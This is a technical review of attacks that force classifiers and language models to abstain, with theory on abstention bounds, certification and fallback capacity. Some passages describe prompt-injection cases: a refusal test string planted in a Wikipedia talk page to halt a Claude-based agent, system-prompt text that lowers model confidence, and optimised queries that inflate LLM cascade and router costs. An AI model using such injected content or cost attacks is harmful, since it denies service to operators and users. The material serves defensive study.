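| GPT-3.5 | multi-step | 68.8%, 58.7% | 58.5% | 28.1% |

The attack can cause additional abstentions only on questions where it lowers the model's confidence. With the direct prompt, it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on 9% of questions, so it could add at most 9% more abstentions at any threshold. With the multi-step prompt, the limit is 58.5%. The multi-step prompt may make the model express doubt more readily, but it also gives an attacker more opportunity to cause abstentions.

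As the last column shows, these results do not measure forced abstention alone. Unlike the underconfidence attack on image classifiers, this attack is allowed to change the answer. When a correct answer becomes wrong, lower confidence is appropriate, and abstaining would help the user.

An attacker who can add words to the system prompt can lower a model's confidence on many later questions. Obadinma and Zhu searched for such words with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most effective candidates over many rounds. They report that their attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and that most of the defences they tried did nothing or made matters worse. They tested mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all of which have been replaced by newer models.

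### A refusal switch used in practice

The clearest real incident exploited a test feature rather than a model's uncertainty or a classifier's mistake. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a fixed string that made Claude models return a refusal, so that they could test how their applications responded. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get this string into a prompt could use it to deny service. It could arrive in a retrieved document, a tool's output or a shared chat. Applications usually resend the earlier conversation with each request, so the refusals continued until someone removed the string or reset the conversation.

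In March 2026, someone placed the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent that ran on Claude. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an account written in the agent's voice, every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. *Blocking Claude* describes a defensive use, in which a website owner puts the string in web pages to stop Claude from processing them. Frichette also cites its use in malware and reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

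## What can be proved about how often a system is forced to abstain

The experiments above tested particular models against particular attacks. A theorem can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. But most theorems about abstaining under attack count only some abstentions. They usually count rejections of inputs the attacker left alone, but not rejections of inputs the attacker altered, such as the stop sign.

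### Rejections in a batch of test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee with no perturbation budget at all, so the attacker may change inputs beyond recognition. They work in the transductive setting, where the learner sees the whole test set, without labels, before it determines which inputs to answer:

1. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from some distribution P.
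2. Nature draws n test inputs from P.
3. An attacker who knows h, the algorithm and all the data replaces any number of these with arbitrary inputs.
4. The learner examines the resulting test set and selects the inputs it will answer.

The main assumption is that the correct labelling rule comes from a known class with a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs on a line, where everything below some point gets one label and everything above it gets the other, and 2 for intervals.

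Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for places where the training data leave the label open:

1. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
2. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

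Here ε is a tolerance for errors, not a perturbation budget. Errors are rare because the correct rule is a candidate in step 1. If h mislabeled accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the whole test set, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm could not stop. Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and the original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

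With probability at least 1 − δ, both the error rate on the altered test set and the rejection rate on the original one are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, δ = 1% and 100,000 examples in each set, this is 5.9%, and with a million in each it is 2.0%. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no learner can do much better in general, since for some classes the two rates must sum to at least a constant times √(d/n).

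The rejection rate in this guarantee refers to the test inputs as they were before the attack. Rejecting an altered input does not count toward this rate if the learner would have accepted the original. The only limit on rejections in the altered test set is ε* plus the share of inputs that the attacker changed. If an attacker changes a fifth of the inputs in the first example, the learner may reject up to 25.9% of the test set, including every changed input.

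An attacker can also cause the learner to reject inputs the attacker hasn't altered. Suppose the positive examples form an interval on a line and the training set contains only negative examples. A learner can then limit itself to k errors by rejecting any stretch of the line that holds more than k test inputs and no training examples. An attacker who sends k + 1 inputs into a stretch with no training examples gets every ordinary input there rejected too. The theorem limits the total number of ordinary inputs rejected, since few of them lie far from all training examples, but 5.9% of 100,000 is still 5,900 inputs, and the attacker has some influence over which ones.

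### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Some systems, such as a car reading road signs, have to respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives one input in each of T rounds. In each round, the attacker either injects an input or lets one be drawn from a fixed distribution. The attacker may inject any number of inputs. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but is never told which inputs were injected. Wrong answers always count as errors, while abstentions count only on inputs that weren't injected.

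Not penalizing abstention on injected inputs suits some applications better than others. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a system that predicts which branch a program will take and starts running it early. If it abstains, it waits for the real result, so an injected input that makes it abstain leaves it no slower than a system that doesn't predict. An altered stop sign would also count as injected in this model, but a self-driving car still needs to recognize the sign.

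The simplest case is learning an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. The learner knows that the cut-off lies between the highest input with one label and the lowest with the other. It abstains in that gap and answers everywhere else, so it never makes a mistake. An attacker can force an abstention in every round by injecting inputs into the gap, but each one comes with a correct label and narrows the gap for later inputs. Heinzler (2025) sets out the argument in detail in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a master's thesis that repairs some of Goel and colleagues' proofs. Of n ordinary inputs, only the nearest on each side of the cut-off would fall in the gap left by the others, so the latest input is one of these with probability at most 2/n. Over a million ordinary rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 expected abstentions.

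For many other classes, including intervals, a learner that never makes a mistake may have to abstain far too often. Goel and colleagues' general algorithm allows some mistakes but learns a lot from each. It tracks the probability that k fresh ordinary inputs could still take every possible combination of labels, given the data so far. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become under each label. If both values are above 60% of the current probability, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts the probability to 60% or less of its previous value. That can happen only a limited number of times before the algorithm moves on to a smaller k. An ordinary input rarely leaves both values high, so the algorithm seldom abstains on ordinary inputs.

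This algorithm needs to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. The table shows how the bounds have improved since, and what happens when the distribution is unknown. The designer can adjust the parameter α to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

| Result | Distribution of ordinary inputs | Wrong answers | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | d² log T | 6d |
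| Blanchard and colleagues | known | order of d log T | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues, d = 1 | unknown | 2√(T log T) | √(T log T) |
| Blanchard and colleagues, injections fixed in advance | unknown | order of T^α | order of dT^(1−α) |

Blanchard and colleagues got their result for a known distribution by combining all values of k into one weighted sum. For any β > 0, their learner makes at most d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes and an expected 2T/β abstentions on ordinary inputs. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and β = T, the limits are 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions. Setting β to 100T lowers the expected abstentions to 0.02 and raises the limit on mistakes to 640. So a designer who knows the distribution can make abstentions on ordinary inputs very rare with a relatively small increase in the limit on mistakes.

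The expected total of mistakes and charged abstentions is much larger when the distribution is unknown. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that it must then grow at least as fast as √T, even when d = 1. The attacker splits the rounds into about √T blocks, each with inputs from a different distribution. One block is ordinary and the rest are injected, but the learner cannot tell from the data which is which. If the learner abstains, there is a chance of about 1/√T that the input was ordinary. If it answers, the chance of a mistake is of the same order, because each block has one rare input with an unexpected label. Each round therefore adds about 1/√T to the expected total, whether the learner abstains or answers.

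Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that covers every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown, provided the attacker fixes the injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap between what algorithms achieved and what is possible. Ignoring constants, a learner with d = 1 could make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 wrongful abstentions in a million rounds, or reduce the abstentions to 100 by making 10,000 mistakes. If the attacker adapts the injections along the way, the guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

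These results protect ordinary inputs as a group but don't guarantee protection for any particular one. Goel and colleagues call an ordinary input attackable if some set of injected inputs would make the learner abstain on it. Their proof for d = 1 shows that few ordinary inputs are attackable (at most about 270 in a million rounds, with their setting), but it doesn't protect those few. Edelman and Goel note that an attacker can use many injections against a single ordinary input while the learner's total error stays low. Someone who wants a particular person's application rejected might therefore succeed even though all these bounds hold.

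Heinzler also extends the cut-off example to noisy labels, where each label is wrong with probability η < 1/2, including those of injected inputs. A single label can no longer rule out a candidate cut-off, so the learner waits until it has M = 16 log T/(1 − 2η)² labelled inputs in the middle third of the gap. It then discards the candidates that fit them clearly worse than the best one. Compared with the true cut-off, the learner makes at most one extra mistake in expectation. Its expected abstentions on ordinary inputs are at most

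6M · log(T/(12M) + 3/2)/log(3/2) + 1

Heinzler considers this bound not much worse than the noiseless one, because it grows with the square of log T instead of log T. But the constants are large. With 10% of labels wrong and a million rounds, the bound is about 28,000 abstentions, compared with 28 without noise. The learner also has to know the distribution, and the proof covers only cut-offs on a line.

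### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorems so far let the attacker submit anything. With a perturbation budget, there is a close link between rejecting altered inputs and labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, starts from a selective classifier with a low robust error with detection, the measure that never charges for rejecting an altered input. From this he builds a classifier that always answers and has at most the same robust error at half the budget. It works as follows:

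1. Run the selective classifier on the input. If it answers, return its label.
2. If it abstains, search within a distance of ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and return the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the selective classifier is robust on some image at budget ε, and an attacker moves the image by at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted input, because the selective classifier accepts the original image, which lies within ε/2 of the perturbed one. Every input the search considers is at most ε from the original, so the selective classifier either labels it correctly or rejects it. The label the search returns is therefore correct.

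When an attacker forces an abstention with at most half the budget, the selective classifier still contains enough information, in principle, to find the right label, but the search is intractable in practice for a neural network. The theorem also doesn't limit how often an attacker can force abstentions, since it holds even for a selective classifier that rejects every altered image.

Tramèr also proves the converse, the special case of Chen and colleagues' rejection-zone theorem mentioned earlier. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be converted into a selective classifier that is robust with detection at ε, but the selective classifier may reject unaltered inputs on which the original was not robust.

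The reduction gives a quick test for claims about detecting adversarial examples. One published CIFAR-10 defence reported 75% robust accuracy with detection for perturbations of length 2.9. If that were true, there would be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that length. Tramèr checked 14 published defences in this way, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

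The classifier implied by such a claim is allowed unlimited computation, but Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to make it good enough. A shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the reduction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical proofs fit this view. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

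### Widening the region where a classifier abstains

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that enlarging the set of inputs on which a fixed classifier abstains always raises its nominal error (the share of unaltered inputs it mislabels or rejects) and lowers its adversarial error (the share of altered inputs it mislabels and accepts), whatever method the designer uses to choose the set. Nominal error rises because the classifier now rejects some unaltered inputs that it used to label correctly, and adversarial error falls because it now rejects some altered inputs that it used to mislabel. If the enlargement adds no inputs of one of these kinds, the corresponding error stays the same. The theorem keeps the boundary between the two classes fixed, so it does not show that a better-trained classifier must make the same tradeoff.

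The improvement under attack disappears if rejecting an altered input also counts as a failure. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 altered inputs correctly, rejects 10 and mislabels 30. Widening the rejection region then turns 15 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones into rejections. The adversarial error falls from 30% to 15%, but the share of inputs without a correct answer rises from 40% to 60%. If the decision boundary stays fixed, widening the region cannot reduce that share, because it only replaces answers with rejections.

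*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move an input's features any distance, but only in a few randomly chosen directions. The paper proves that any classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to this attacker, however well separated the classes are. For example, if the boundary between two classes is straight, a line in a random direction will almost certainly cross it somewhere. A classifier that abstains far from all its training examples can do much better, because a random line is unlikely to pass close to examples of the wrong class when there are many features. But the same attacker can force that classifier to abstain on any input by moving the input far enough from the training examples.

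### Certifying that a system will answer

As with OOD detectors, proving that an attack cannot force abstention requires a lower bound on the confidence score. The correct label must keep the highest score, and that score must stay at or above the rejection threshold, for every altered version of the input within the attack budget. An ordinary certificate shows only that the label stays the same.

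The difference can be large. If a certifier gives the winning class c a lower bound l_c on its logit and every other class i an upper bound uᵢ, then the softmax probability of c is always at least

1 / (1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l_c))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Suppose there are two classes, with l_c = 4 and an upper bound of 3 for the rival. The label is certified, but the bound on its probability is only 73%, so a system with a threshold of 90% might still abstain. A certificate of acceptance would need a gap of 2.2 between the bounds instead of just more than zero. With 42 rivals that all have the same upper bound, it would need a gap of 5.9. These requirements can be stricter than necessary, because the logits may never reach their worst values all at once.

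Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer bounds. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and uses the average probability of the label, g(x), as its confidence score. A change of length r can then lower the score no further than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If g(x) is 0.99 and both σ and r are 0.25, the score stays above 0.90. In practice, the operator has to estimate g(x) from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The noise can also make the classifier less accurate.

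A developer can compute such certificates on a labelled test set and measure the share of inputs that have both a correct label and a certificate. The system would still answer at least that share correctly under any attack within the budget.

Some systems run a certifier on every input and abstain when it fails. To prove that an attacker can't force such a system to abstain on an image, one must show that the certifier succeeds on every altered version the attacker could produce, as well as on the original. If the certifier checks that the label is stable within ε and the attacker can also move the image by up to ε, the label has to stay the same everywhere within 2ε of the original. Even this is enough only if the certifier is perfect, because one that relies on loose bounds may fail on an altered image whose label is stable.

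### Returning several labels instead of none

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of choosing between one label and none. In a simple version, the designer picks a probability cut-off that the correct label reaches in at least 90% of held-out examples. For each new input, the system returns every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

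An attacker can break this guarantee by pushing the correct label's probability below the cut-off. Robust versions prevent this by lowering the cut-off in advance. If no change within the attacker's budget can move any label's probability by more than 0.1, lowering the cut-off by 0.1 keeps the correct label in the set at least 90% of the time, even under attack.

The robust cut-off makes the sets larger. If a sign gets 60% for "stop" and 35% for "yield", the set contains only "stop" with the original cut-off of 0.4, but both labels with the robust cut-off of 0.3. A car that can act only on a single label then has to fall back on something else, even though nobody has altered the sign.

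An attacker can also enlarge a set on purpose. A sign with 70% for "stop" and 25% for "yield" still gets a single label under the robust cut-off. If the attacker raises "yield" to 35%, the system returns both labels. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only how often sets lack the correct label. Preventing this kind of forced abstention would require every wrong label to start below 20%.

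## Whether a reject option gives attackers more to attack

An attacker can force a classifier to abstain only if the classifier has a reject option. Lorenz and colleagues therefore describe abstention as a new failure mode with its own security risks. They note that earlier researchers concentrated on building better certifiers and wrote little about what a system does after it abstains.

The case for rejection is that a wrong answer usually does more harm than a missing one. *When Not to Classify* (2017) argues that rejecting an attack can lead to a cautious action instead of a drastic one, for instance in medicine, robotics or finance. Rejecting also reveals less to someone querying the model to copy it. Kato and colleagues add that classifiers may be unable to answer correctly anyway. They cite a proof that every classifier has adversarial perturbations, and conclude that a classifier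 should abstain on the severe ones.

### Fewer wrong answers, more missing ones

Both claims can be true of the same system. Take a fixed classifier that always answers, and a fixed perturbation budget. Let w be the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels, either unaltered or after some alteration within the budget.

Now add a rejection region. The system abstains on anything inside the region and otherwise returns the same label as before. Two shares describe what an attacker can do to it:

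- w′ is the share of inputs with a version that lies outside the region and gets a wrong label, so the attacker can get an error accepted.
- d′ is the share of inputs with a version that either lies inside the region or gets a wrong label, so the attacker can prevent a correct answer.

Any input that counts towards w′ has a mislabelled version, so it also counts towards w. Any input that counts towards w has a mislabelled version too, and the system now either rejects that version or returns the wrong label, so the input counts towards d′. Therefore

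w′ ≤ w ≤ d′

This holds for a rejection region of any shape, and for changed words or stickers as well as changed pixels. Suppose that w = 0.50, w′ = 0.30 and d′ = 0.70. The inputs then fall into four groups:

| Share of inputs | Worst outcome without a reject option | Worst outcome with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| 20% | wrong answer | abstention |
| 20% | correct answer | abstention |
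| 30% | correct answer | correct answer |

Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of an abstention. Let an accepted error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, between 0 and 1, and suppose the attacker always causes the most expensive outcome available. The average loss is w without the reject option and w′ + c(d′ − w′) with it, so the reject option helps when

c < (w − w′)/(d′ − w′)

In the example, the break-even is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If an abstention costs $45, as the industrial repair monitor's designers estimated, the reject option saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than $90. The break-even cannot exceed 1, so a reject option can't help against this attacker if an abstention costs as much as a wrong answer.

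The result changes if the attacker is less thorough. With a reject option, an attacker who only wants errors accepted, and gives up on inputs where that is impossible, succeeds on 30% of inputs instead of 50% and causes few abstentions. An attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers benefits from the reject option, because they can do so on 70% of inputs instead of 50%.

The measurements that Chen and colleagues made of CPR, the defence that rejects inputs with unstable labels, give a rough break-even for trained networks at the budget used in training:

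| Data | Base training | w | w′ | d′ | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 15.3% | 3.9% | at least 87.7% | 0.14 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 10.7% | 4.2% | at least 99.6% | 0.07 |
| SVHN | AT | 54.9% | 44.2% | at least 57.4% | 0.81 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 48.0% | 38.0% | at least 49.0% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 52.4% | 43.3% | at least 55.6% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.3% | 42.9% | at least 54.1% | 0.75 |

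The w′ figures also include rejections of unaltered images, which makes the break-even look too low, while the lower limits on d′ make it look too high. The contrast between the data sets is large enough to remain despite both biases. On handwritten digits, CPR is worth having under constant attack only if an abstention does less than about a seventh as much harm as an error, because CPR has few errors to prevent there and exposes nearly every digit to forced abstention. On the two sets of colour photographs, CPR helps even if an abstention does about 70% as much harm as an error.

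### Retrained classifiers and rare attacks

The proof compares the same classifier with and without a rejection region. If the designer also retrains the classifier, its labels change, and either inequality can fail. Laidlaw and Feizi give a reason to expect retraining to help somewhat. In their two-dimensional illustration, an ordinary robust classifier needs a boundary that winds between neighbouring points of different classes. A network that learns to classify and abstain together can abstain in the narrow gaps and use a simpler boundary elsewhere.

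Retraining could therefore reduce w′ by more than a fixed rejection region would, and could even bring d′ below the old classifier's w. But a classifier without a reject option could do as well on d′. Suppose the designer replaces every rejection in the retrained system with an arbitrary label. No attack within the budget could cause a rejection on inputs outside d′, so the system still labels them correctly under any such attack. The resulting classifier always answers and is wrong under attack on at most a share d′ of inputs. So if the goal is to guarantee correct answers, the best classifier without a reject option is at least as good as the best one with it.

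The break-even also changes if an attacker reaches only some inputs. Let p be the share of inputs under attack. Among the others, let e be the share that the classifier mislabels without a reject option, e′ the share it still mislabels and accepts with one, and q the share it rejects. If the attacked inputs are otherwise typical, the reject option helps when

c < [p(w − w′) + (1 − p)(e − e′)] / [p(d′ − w′) + (1 − p)q]

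The CIFAR-10 network in Galil and El-Yaniv's paper has an error rate of about 5%. Rejecting a fifth of the images leaves 0.4% of all images both accepted and misclassified, so the break-even without an attack is 0.046/0.20 = 0.23. With the attack figures from the example above, the break-even rises to 0.24 if 1% of inputs are under attack and 0.28 if 10% are. When attacks are rare, whether to add a reject option depends almost entirely on how well it works on ordinary inputs.

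Whether a defence against forced abstention improves accuracy overall also depends on how common attacks are. SARD, the robust rejector from Montreuil and colleagues, loses some accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, so it gives more correct answers overall than the existing method only if more than about 15% of inputs are under the untargeted attack. But in estimating California house prices, both methods had an error of 0.17 without an attack. Under an attack that sent inputs to the weakest expert, the existing method's error rose to 0.41 and SARD's to 0.18.

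### What an abstention costs the system

So far c has been a fixed number, but it depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that give a worse answer from those that use more resources or give no answer. The first kind includes a simpler model, hand-written rules and even a constant reply. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, its average utility is

U = (1 − a) · U_model + a · U_fallback

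Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 70%. At a normal abstention rate of 2%, the system is right 94.5% of the time. If an attacker raises the rate to 90%, the system's accuracy falls to 72.5%.

The second kind includes a slower, more precise certifier and a human reviewer. The average cost per input is then

C = C_model + a · C_fallback

The model runs on every input, whatever the abstention rate, and a person classifies the inputs it abstains on. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify something. If the model takes 1 unit of time and a person takes 1,000, the average time per input is 21 units at a 2% abstention rate and 901 at 90%.

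The utility formula uses fixed averages, but an attack also changes which inputs the fallback receives. Normally the fallback gets the hard ones. Forced abstentions add inputs that the model could have handled, and a person who can't see the perturbation will probably find many of them easy. Lorenz and colleagues also assume that the model is much more useful than the fallback, but a careful human reviewer may well be more accurate than the model. Forced abstentions could then improve the answers, and the harm would be the expense and delay.

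Language model cascades are a clear example of how forced abstention can raise costs, because their fallback is a stronger model. A cascade gives each query to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if a decision module assigns the answer low confidence. One early cascade cut costs by up to 98.3%. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, added optimised text to queries and raised a cascade's token cost by up to 148.9% and its running time by up to 108.9%. If every query escalates, the operator pays for both models, which is more than using the expensive one alone.

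Routers have a similar weakness, although they choose a model before any model has answered. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested four routers with attacks meant to send queries to the expensive model. Against two of them, an attacker with partial knowledge of the router succeeded close to 90% of the time.

The cost formula also implies a limit on the damage. If every abstention costs the same, an attacker can multiply the average cost by at most 1/a, where a is the abstention rate before the attack. Systems that rarely abstain on clean data save the most money, but an attack can also raise their costs by the largest factor. A cascade that already escalates 40% of its queries can become at most 2.5 times as expensive, while a system that normally abstains on 2% could become almost 50 times as expensive.

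### A review queue under attack

Averages don't show what happens when the fallback runs out of capacity. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and normally rejects 2% of them, sending those 200 to reviewers who can handle 500 a day.

An attacker then forces abstentions on 500 of the 10,000 inputs. About 10 of these would have gone to review anyway, so the daily load rises from 200 to 690, which is 190 more than the reviewers can handle. After ten days, 1,900 cases are waiting, nearly four days' work. Once the attack stops, the reviewers can clear 300 extra cases a day, so they need more than six days to catch up.

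The attacker altered only 5% of the inputs, and altering just over 3% (307 a day) would have exceeded the reviewers' capacity. The system still answers more than 93% of inputs automatically, so its overall abstention rate doesn't look alarming. Most of the harm may fall on people whose inputs the attacker didn't alter. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the 190 ordinary inputs that the system rejects each day wait as long as the attacker's.

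An operator could shorten the queue by lowering the rejection threshold, but the system would then accept more wrong answers. An attacker who wants errors accepted might flood the queue to get the operator to lower the threshold.

### Whose inputs the attacker can alter

An attacker who can alter only their own inputs has little to gain from a single forced abstention. Lorenz and colleagues mention an authentication system that refuses access when it can't identify someone. A person who alters their own photograph to confuse the system locks only themselves out. To hurt anyone else, such an attacker has to use up the capacity of a fallback that others share.

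In Lorenz and colleagues' app-store example, a classifier scans every new app and update for malware, and people review the cases that it can't certify. A developer who has poisoned the public malware data used in training can put the trigger in many of their own apps. Each app is only sent to manual review, but together they can delay everyone's releases. If an app does contain malware, the developer might also prefer to have it checked by a tired reviewer than by the classifier.

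The store can defend against this by limiting the number of reviews per account. With a limit of five a day, the attacker in the queue example would need 100 accounts. The store could also give each developer a separate place in the queue, so that a developer who submits many apps doesn't delay another developer's first app.

These limits fail if the attacker can alter other people's inputs. In the example, the attacker could instead hide the trigger in a software library that many developers use. The rejected apps would then come from honest developers, and a limit on each account would only punish them. It would be better to look for what the rejected apps have in common, because inspecting the library once could settle hundreds of cases.

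A traffic sign is also a shared input. In Lorenz and colleagues' other example, a sticker on a sign triggers their certifier backdoor, and every passing car with the tampered model has to hand control to its driver. Each driver loses the self-driving feature at that sign however few cars are on the road, so the attacker doesn't need to exhaust any resource. One sticker causes a new abstention each time such a car passes, so the number of altered objects is a poor guide to the number of abstentions.

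The break-even also depends on which inputs the attacker controls. Attackers who control only their own inputs can usually affect just a small share p, and the loss per abstention stays low until the fallback reaches capacity. Someone who controls a shared sign, library or document may affect many inputs at once, or may target one victim whose loss barely changes the average.

### Whether the fallback should carry the full load

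Lorenz and colleagues advise that a fallback should be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can trigger it consistently, even though tests on clean data suggest that it will see only occasional cases. A simpler model or a set of rules can often do this with few resources. Human drivers can also serve as a fallback at full load, since each car has its own driver.

The advice is hard to follow for human review. The operator in the queue example would need enough staff to review 10,000 cases a day, 20 times their current capacity and 50 times the normal load. With that many people on duty, the classifier would save very little money.

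A smaller human fallback can be strained without any attacker, as happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, and slow responses added to the congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

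In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars in one city asked for help at once, and no cars elsewhere did, each agent would have about 21 requests to answer. Outsiders can't tell how close such teams normally are to their limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often its cars need help.

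More staff might not have been enough. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some stopped cars also blocked others, so the order in which agents helped them mattered.

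The blackout also shows why assuming a fixed cost c for every abstention can mislead. One stopped car may cause a short delay, but hundreds stopped together can block a fire engine. Each abstention does more harm when more of them happen at once, and an attacker can choose when they happen.

Waymo has since added a system for prioritising problems and given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they ask for help less often. This is sensible in a blackout, which the company can confirm independently. It would be riskier during an attack, because someone may have altered the doubtful inputs that the system now answers so that it gets them wrong.

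If the operator can't afford full capacity, it could add a second fallback for when the first is full, such as a slower service or a place where a car can park safely. The second fallback has to handle the full load, but it can be much cruder than a person.

Lorenz and colleagues also call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Such a guarantee would help with planning only if the number of inputs the attacker can alter were also limited. If a developer could prove that d′ is at most 0.70, an attacker able to alter every input in the queue example could still send up to 7,000 cases a day to reviewers who can handle 500. If the attacker could alter only 500 inputs and couldn't choose which, at most about 350 of them would go to review. Adding the usual 190 from the other inputs would bring the load to 540, which the team could handle with a few extra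 reviewers.
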